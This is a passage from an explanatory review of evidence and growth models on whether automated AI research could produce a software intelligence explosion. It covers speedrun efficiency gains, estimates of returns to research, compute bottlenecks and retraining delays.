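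Gundlach had the language model Claude sort each record into one category and then checked a sample. Changes to architecture contributed most, but these were small alterations, such as extra connections between layers, and none was as radical as replacing the transformer. Most records beat the previous one by a modest factor. METR found that architecture dominated the early records, followed by attention (the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another) and ways of splitting work between chips. Optimizers and low-level code became more important later.

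Each step was small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which covers some of the 2025 records, roughly estimates that ten changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds in total and six engineering changes saved 9. No single change saved more than 4 seconds. By June 2026 even less time remained to save. Wang (2026) reported that an AI-driven project had lowered the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

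Engineers can speed up a run by using fewer operations or by making the chips do the same operations faster. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate how many operations each record run used, and found that the number fell by almost the same factor as the clock time. Everything else made the runs only about 1.1 times faster over the whole competition, partly because the starting program, written in 2024, already used the chips well.

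For the earlier period, Gundlach made a rough calculation from the cost of training GPT-2's largest version, which was perhaps $50,000 in 2019 and $672 in Karpathy's 2024 replication. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 10 and fewer operations a factor of about 3, which leaves a factor of a little over 2 for better use of the chips. The inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so that last factor might be negligible or quite large. In any case, much of the engineering that improves chip use makes larger runs possible, which a competition with a fixed small model doesn't reward.

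The speedrun's gains carried over to somewhat larger models. The competition's second track starts from a 350-million-parameter model, and most of its progress came from applying the small track's innovations, essentially in one step. The total gains on the two tracks were similar. Training curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model show savings only slightly smaller than those at 124 million. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the improvements behind nanochat's $73 training run came from the speedrun.

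Some of the tricks probably work at only one size, and the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, expects several not to scale. Gundlach found no clear case of an improvement that becomes much more valuable in larger runs. A small-model contest would be unlikely to turn up such an improvement, since entrants have no reason to submit a change that helps only at a thousand times the compute.

Gundlach's two sources of evidence also differ somewhat. For 2019 to 2023, the retraining experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain at this scale, while the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. He suspects both that entrants have tuned their programs to the benchmark and that his earlier study missed some innovations.

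### Searching for ideas with limited compute

Automated researchers would want to test ideas in small runs because they could do many more of them, but an improvement that depends on scale may fail such a test. Suppose a new method's efficiency gain grows with scale as fast as the transformer's, but the method only breaks even with the old one at 10¹⁸ operations. In a trial at 10¹⁶ operations, it would need more than four times as much compute as the old method. A researcher that kept only methods that did better in small trials would discard it, although it would cut compute about 20-fold at 10²² operations.

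A designer can guard against this by testing each idea at several sizes and comparing slopes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found the transformer's steeper slope this way, with final experiments that took three days on eight older chips. Small runs can identify a promising idea, but they predict its value poorly, as the wide range of the extrapolated totals shows. They would also still miss an idea that doesn't work at all below a certain size.

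The benefits of some post-training methods may depend on scale. A model practising on problems with checkable answers must solve some of them before there is any success to reinforce, so a very small model may learn almost nothing. In its August 2026 analysis *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers scale dependence likely in post-training but finds no conclusive evidence for it.

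Forethought also considers what the retraining results imply for a software intelligence explosion. Using the paper's first version, which extended the curves to 2025, it compares a halving time of about 7 months for developers whose runs kept growing with about 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. Progress with frozen compute would then be roughly half as fast as the usual estimates suggest. Even 13 months may be too optimistic, because Forethought dates the 155-fold gain to 2017 to 2025, whereas Gundlach counts it from 2012 to 2023, which gives about 18 months. Most of that gain also came from the transformer, and another discovery like it is not guaranteed.

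However, past progress may be a poor guide. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute makes a new set of ideas useful, and that people have barely explored the most recent sets. A company that stopped buying chips today could still search through ideas that nobody could use in 2017. Far more ideas might be available to a software intelligence explosion that began after training runs had reached 10³² operations than to one that began at 10²⁷.

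Growing compute makes existing ideas more valuable. A method that cuts compute needs threefold today might cut them a hundredfold in later, larger runs, and would be easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would stand out immediately. Forethought concludes that governments could limit AI progress fairly well by capping the size of training runs, but would struggle to hold back new algorithms while runs kept growing.

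Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the dependence on compute with two simple equations. In the usual model, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so better algorithms help without limit. In an extreme scale-dependent version,

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Automated researchers could therefore discover much better algorithms and still have to wait for more chips to use them.

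But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed compute budget, and AI systems limited to one might find many. Academic laboratories already do some of this searching.

The speedrun offers a small test of that possibility, since its entrants had a strong incentive to improve training at one fixed size. They achieved a 31-fold gain, but only 1.6-fold of it came from ideas they invented. The rest relied on research from a field whose computing power kept growing. However, most entrants were volunteers, and they couldn't change the data, although better data seems to have been the larger source of gains at that scale. Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could find better data by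 trial, because they can train small models on different selections of text and compare their performance.

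## Growth models and the returns to research

If chips and human staff are held fixed, whether efficiency gains could sustain themselves depends on how much each extra unit of research improves efficiency and how quickly further gains become harder to find. Economists have studied the same two quantities in farming, medicine and computer chips, and most models of recursive self-improvement use their equation.

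### The Jones law of motion

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. For algorithmic efficiency, it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is efficiency, *E* is research effort, such as the number of people or AI systems doing research, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency.

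The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of efficiency. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, because many of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate achieved by the same staff halves each time efficiency doubles.

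The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

When λ is 1, *r* is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If a field does as much research in the next few years as in its whole history so far, its efficiency quadruples when *r* is 2 but rises only 1.4-fold when *r* is 0.5.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers what happens if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then the stock of compute, *c*, multiplied by efficiency, or *E* = *cA*. Putting this into the Jones law gives

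$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is greater than β (*r* > 1), the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If *r* is 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If *r* is less than 1, the extra AI researchers can't make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth slows.

The same equation shows how much each doubling of efficiency speeds up or delays the next. Each doubling takes 2 to the power of (β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ equal to 1, this becomes

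$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

Starting from a first doubling of 6 months, three values of *r* give the following times in months.

| Doubling | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
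| Total for five | 16.9 | 30 | 43.7 |
| Total for ten | 19.8 | 60 | 148 |

With *r* equal to 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency would become infinite after about 20.5 months. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so some limit missing from the equation must slow growth before then.

Progress can be fast at first even when *r* is low. If automation began with so many AI researchers that the first doubling took 6 days instead of 6 months, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, would take about 148 days with *r* at 0.8, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. Conversely, progress that accelerates from a slow start can take years to become remarkable.

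Duplicated effort makes the acceleration more gradual but doesn't change the threshold. With *r* still at 2 and λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last instead of 71%.

The threshold of *r* = 1 is exact only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, as it does for inference efficiency. For training efficiency, nobody knows whether a model trained with twice the effective compute does the work of two older ones. Epoch AI therefore cautions against putting too much weight on the threshold when *r* is estimated from data on training efficiency.

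### Estimates of *r*

A rough estimate of *r* needs only two numbers. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the two terms on the right of the Jones law must cancel out, which happens when

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

If efficiency doubles every year in a field whose staff doubles every two years, *r* is 2. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) recommend this method only for rough calculations. Fitting the full equation takes at least four measurements of efficiency at different dates, but researchers have only one average growth rate for most kinds of software.

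Computer chess is an exception. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, test proposed changes and estimate how much playing strength each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. They estimated *r* at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold, so the data don't rule out acceleration. Counting tests also measures experiments rather than thought, so if testing grew faster than the number of developers, an estimate based on people would be higher.

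For image recognition, logic solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning, the same researchers had only a single average rate of progress and a count of authors who had published on the subject. They started with a wide range of plausible values and narrowed it using that one measurement. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but the uncertainty was too large for any of these results to be statistically significant. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight because its data are the best.

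Returns to software research still look high compared with those for the whole economy. In an earlier study, the economist Nicholas Bloom and others found an *r* of 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch AI's replication gave about 0.25. In a fully automated loop with *r* at 0.25, each doubling would take eight times as long as the one before.

Eth and Davidson found that software progress in several fields had probably been faster than growth in the number of researchers. One of their examples is inference efficiency, the kind that fits the model best. According to OpenAI, the compute needed to run an image-recognition network at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Eth and Davidson add that efficiency figures leave out some progress, such as the changes that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

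Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a central value of 1.2. Tadepalli collects this and other published estimates. The last column of the table below converts them into doubling times for a fully automated loop with λ equal to 1.

| Source | Field and data | Central *r* | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
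|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess; strength gained and changes tested | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields; efficiency and number of researchers | not given | 1–4 | between no change and 41% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden for Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models; efficiency and published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |
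| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision; efficiency and published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the five rows are weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be, because several use the same few measurements of progress in image recognition. All but one of the ranges also include values at or below 1, and the remaining range depends heavily on how one counts research effort.

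### Ho and Whitfill's case for experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the highest central estimate in the table, argued in 2025 that data of this kind can't settle the question. Their first objection is that nobody has a good measure of research effort. For language models, they counted published papers on language processing, but this leaves out other research that the field benefits from. The shortcuts between layers in the transformer, for instance, were heavily inspired by work on computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would be no better, because most have nothing to do with language.

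Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. From late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, and using a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, they get

$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

(The numbers are natural logarithms of the yearly factors.) For the same kind of AI, changing the measure of effort moves *r* from 1.89 to just below the threshold. The lower figure isn't clearly better, since OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Research effort in the wider field has probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI, and using that slower growth rate would raise the estimate.

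Erdil and colleagues describe an even more basic difficulty. Often, no available measure of effort fits the record better than the assumption that effort makes no difference, which is the least that any serious measure should do.

Measures of progress are weak too. An average rate can't show whether progress sped up when reasoning models appeared, and any mistake in the statistical model behind an efficiency estimate carries over into *r*.

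Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones law applies to a software intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, but experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the technology limits how much a sudden increase in research effort can help, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

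Research may also depend on experiments that run on a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, this limit would cut the effective value of *r* by two thirds. Their estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and even the top of its range would be only just above 1.

They propose experiments instead. One set would measure how much software progress comes from better data, because a large share would make them less confident in a software intelligence explosion. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment described earlier has since addressed this question for small models. Another would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group discovered. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

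Ho and Whitfill admit that only a few companies could afford to run the last test at the largest scale. One reader of their essay thought it would be more useful to study the tasks AI would have to take over and what currently prevents it.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli builds those tasks into the growth model. Under the Jones law, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The law therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The law treats copies of a weak AI system the same way.

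His model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Writing better code with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency, because the AI system could already write code. People do the remaining tasks, and the number of people and the number of chips are fixed.

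Two limits apply to the total amount of research:

$$\text{research} \le L + X \qquad\qquad \text{research} \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

*L* is the number of human researchers, *X* is the amount of AI labour, expressed as an equivalent number of people, and α is capability. The parameter σ describes how far extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. If σ is 0, extra work can't compensate at all. Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61 allows some compensation.

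Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and AI can do half of the tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, the second limit caps the company's research at the equivalent of about 590 people, because humans must still do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth, and the cap rises to more than 36,000. A company that kept making its AI more efficient without increasing the range of tasks it could do would eventually run into this cap. Economists call the general problem the Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve most slowly come to limit overall progress.

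Now suppose AI learns to do nearly everything but its efficiency stops improving. If the company's chips supply the equivalent of 200 researchers, the first limit caps its total research labour at the equivalent of 300 researchers. Greater capability doesn't raise that total, because it only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. A fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth if ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows in this case too.

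Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns to research. When cumulative research effort doubles, the returns for efficiency are the number of times AI labour doubles, and the returns for capability are the number of times the cap set by human tasks doubles. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the lower of the two, which must exceed 1.

Eth and Davidson's analysis of a software intelligence explosion starts from AI systems that can do all of the research. Tadepalli's model doesn't require full automation. Some human tasks always remain, but progress can still accelerate if the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough.

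### From time horizons to capability

The returns to efficiency take two inputs. Tadepalli uses his pooled estimate of 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and growth of about 2.4-fold a year for the research staff of leading AI companies. In natural logarithms, this gives

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

The returns to capability are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI model completes 50% of the time. The longest time horizon of any model has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if the supply of chips stopped growing.

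He then needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. The 96 METR tasks with measured human completion times suggest that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. In symbols, the share of work in tasks longer than *T* falls in proportion to *T* to the power of −1.31. Putting everything together,

$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.45$$

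where 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon. Each doubling of research effort would therefore raise the cap set by human tasks about 11-fold, but make AI only about 2.1 times as efficient.

The capability figure's apparent margin above the threshold depends on a small number of long tasks. Tadepalli fitted the exponent of 1.31 to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting it to all tasks of over an hour gives 0.52, which would lower the returns to about 1.4. The returns would fall further, to about 0.5 and well below the threshold, if extra work on one task also couldn't make up for a lack of work on another. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so AI may be taking over research more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

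The estimated returns to research are sensitive to the efficiency figure. Tadepalli's pooled rate gives half its weight to the price-based estimate for inference, and using that estimate alone would raise the returns to about 1.4. It gives a sixth of its weight to the gains from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that don't depend on scale, and using only those would lower the returns to about 0.1.

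### What the 49% means

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. The returns to efficiency and the returns to capability both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the returns to capability exceeded 1 in 37%, only the returns to efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for the returns to efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

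The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions, and it would change if Tadepalli chose different ranges. He warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He adds that even if the model were literally true, the data couldn't support a precise probability, because they are noisy and come from past rather than current AI development. The data also cover different periods, since his staff figures mostly start in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

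The 49% also includes some very mild explosions, because a draw with returns of 1.01 counts as much as one with returns of 2. If researchers didn't duplicate one another's work, each doubling of efficiency at his central estimate of 1.07 would take about 4% less time than the last. Efficiency would have to double about 15 times, a gain of more than 30,000-fold, before the pace of progress doubled.

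A more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, as its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress was also the largest source of uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Learning its true value would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The figures don't add up to 100% because the effect of each input depends on the others. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

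In Tadepalli's model, governments could prevent a software intelligence explosion by lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6%, however fast capability improved. But the cut is this small only because the central estimate of the returns is so close to 1. At the top of the 95% interval, the returns would have to fall by about 60%.

The model leaves out experiment compute. It also does not separately represent AI with better research judgement than any person, which some forecasters expect to drive an explosion. In the model, such an advance would appear only as higher efficiency on tasks that AI could already do.

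### How strong the feedback is now

Tadepalli asks where past trends lead in the long run, while Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the feedback is today. They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so a low elasticity at any link weakens the whole loop.

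Better algorithms raise AI capability, which raises research effort, which produces better algorithms. With hardware and human staff fixed, this loop sustains an acceleration if

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{\text{effort, capability}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability, efficiency}} > 1$$

The first term is the *r* of the Jones law. The second is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and the third is how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms.

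Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their capability elasticity is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency or training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index.

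That leaves the response of research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence, so they work out how large it would need to be:

$$1 \times \varepsilon_{\text{effort, capability}} \times 6.5 > 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon_{\text{effort, capability}} > 0.15$$

The loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15%.

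Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain gives the 9% figure, but meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

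This conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, slightly below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. An overestimate in the productivity figure would have the opposite effect, and the available data aren't enough to determine which error is larger.

The average may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If Claude's first 8 points of improvement hadn't helped researchers at all and the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

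Another method in the same paper suggests that the threshold is further away. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that an extra index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Even at 30%, the share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. AI companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments.

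### Growth spurts

The elasticities can also fall during an acceleration. AI may improve some algorithms much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose that training a model takes 100 hours of computing, split equally between two processes. If AI makes the first process 100 times as efficient but can't improve the second, the total falls to 50.5 hours. Improving the first process further can save at most another half hour, so progress then depends on the second. Gains also run out when an algorithm nears a natural limit, such as full use of a chip.

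METR found a similar pattern when it compared what people and AI agents achieved on the NanoGPT speedrun for the same money. From interviews with contributors, it estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If this is typical, doubling the number of AI researchers is worth much less than doubling the number of human ones, and a model that treats them as equivalent overstates the feedback. However, the test covers only one small program that people had already optimised heavily, and better agents might level off later.

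Algorithmic efficiency could also accelerate without a matching acceleration in most of the economy, because the feedback loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. AI might become much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, including optimising its own training code, while improving more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or human judgement.

Companies could replace much of this guesswork with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The most informative way to test how well labour can substitute for compute would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but this would be expensive. Companies could more cheaply ask their managers how much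 more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

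## Limits from computing power and training time

High returns to research won't sustain recursive self-improvement if something other than research labour runs short. Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a new model can't help until its training ends. Even if neither constraint stops the process, efficiency gains will eventually reach a limit.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

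AI companies often spend a large part of their computing power on experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues note. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much experiment compute. How much this would slow progress depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), the kind of formula that Tadepalli uses to combine research tasks:

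$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, and all three start at 1. The weights of ½ make the two inputs equally important at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the pace of progress.

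Suppose that ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. Then

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-0.2}\right]^{-5}$$

As *L* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and *Y* approaches ½ to the power of −5, which is 32. No amount of AI labour can make progress more than 32 times as fast as it was at the start.

| Research labour | Pace with ρ = −0.4 | Pace with ρ = −0.2 | Pace with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
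| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The exponent hardly matters when labour increases tenfold, but when labour increases a millionfold, it determines whether the speed-up is sixfold or a thousandfold.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. Suppose ρ is still −0.2, but a shortage of chips is already the main limit on research, so compute has a weight of 0.8. The ceiling then drops from 32 to 3. If compute has a weight of 0.2, the ceiling rises to 3,125. Compute has grown much faster than research staff, so it would be a coincidence if the two limited research equally today.

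### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other in AI research. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Values above 1 mean that the two are good substitutes, and values below 1 mean that a shortage of either holds back research.

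In Whitfill and Wu's growth model, AI progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips if σ and the returns to research, *r*, are both above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But then a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which they find fairly implausible.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, their pay, the price of renting chips and the compute used for research. They used these estimates to infer how easily compute can replace labour. If labour becomes more expensive relative to compute and a company responds by using much more compute per employee, the two are presumably good substitutes.

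In the first version of the analysis, a 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee, which puts σ at 2.58, well above the threshold. In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

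Both results come from the same trend, in which companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on staff. Compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so this looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. When compute is measured in experiments, companies were spending a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

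I wouldn't put much weight on either figure.

 

The first version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right. The second depends on a crude assumption. Whitfill and Wu had only one report on how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, with a third as much going to research compute as to training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

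The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. In the CES formula with equal weights, it would cap the pace at about 300 times the original.

Another difficulty is that pay may not be the main limit on adding staff. A fast-growing company may be short of managers to train new people, and so buy chips even when it would rather have researchers. Whitfill has agreed that such shortages would bias the estimate.

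### Can experiments get cheaper?

Estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI research is different because researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The input assumed to be fixed would then grow along with the labour.

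Experiments on models of a given ability become less useful as the best models improve. If a useful experiment always takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run 100 at a time, however efficient its algorithms are. Whitfill and Wu make the same assumption in their second version, where an efficiency gain enlarges the final training run and the experiments in equal proportion.

Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the total computing power. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

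This is a good argument against the strictest form of the objection, but a weaker forecast of what would happen if hardware stayed fixed, because experiments were still growing in absolute size throughout those years. Small tests can also miss improvements that depend on scale, such as the transformer, so researchers would have to extrapolate correctly for the ideas that are hardest to judge early.

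Davidson gives other reasons to distrust the economic estimates. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while full automation could change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding more workers rather than cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Over longer periods, people also reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and fast AI systems might do this in days or weeks.

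He also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. A ceiling below 10 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up today's progress tenfold, even though they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This estimate is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed, and he accepts that a sceptic could say the ceiling is low.

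### The time it takes to train a successor

Each generation of models needs its own training run, because better training code doesn't change existing weights. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. If the rest of the development cycle shrank to a few days, training would take up nearly all of the total time.

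A company can use an efficiency gain to shorten training or to train a more capable model, but it can't get the full benefit of both. If training efficiency doubles, a company that usually trains for three months can keep that schedule and get a more capable model, or match its previous model in six weeks.

Davidson's rough median estimate is that efficiency must double five times before research runs twice as fast. For training to speed up equally, the company must use one more doubling to halve the length of its training runs. This raises the total from five doublings to six, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is much larger in extreme scenarios. If a single doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research, shortening the training runs would raise the requirement from one doubling to two.

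This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also modelled a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days. The table shows how many months efficiency takes to become infinite in that model.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
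|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. These figures may still understate the delay, because the model keeps adding to one long training run instead of starting again. However, the retraining columns leave out gains that need no retraining, such as faster inference code.

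### How the length of a cycle shapes the curve

Ord draws a more general conclusion about the generation time, his term for the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. In practice, improvements arrive in steps, but growth equations like the Jones law treat improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain helped immediately.

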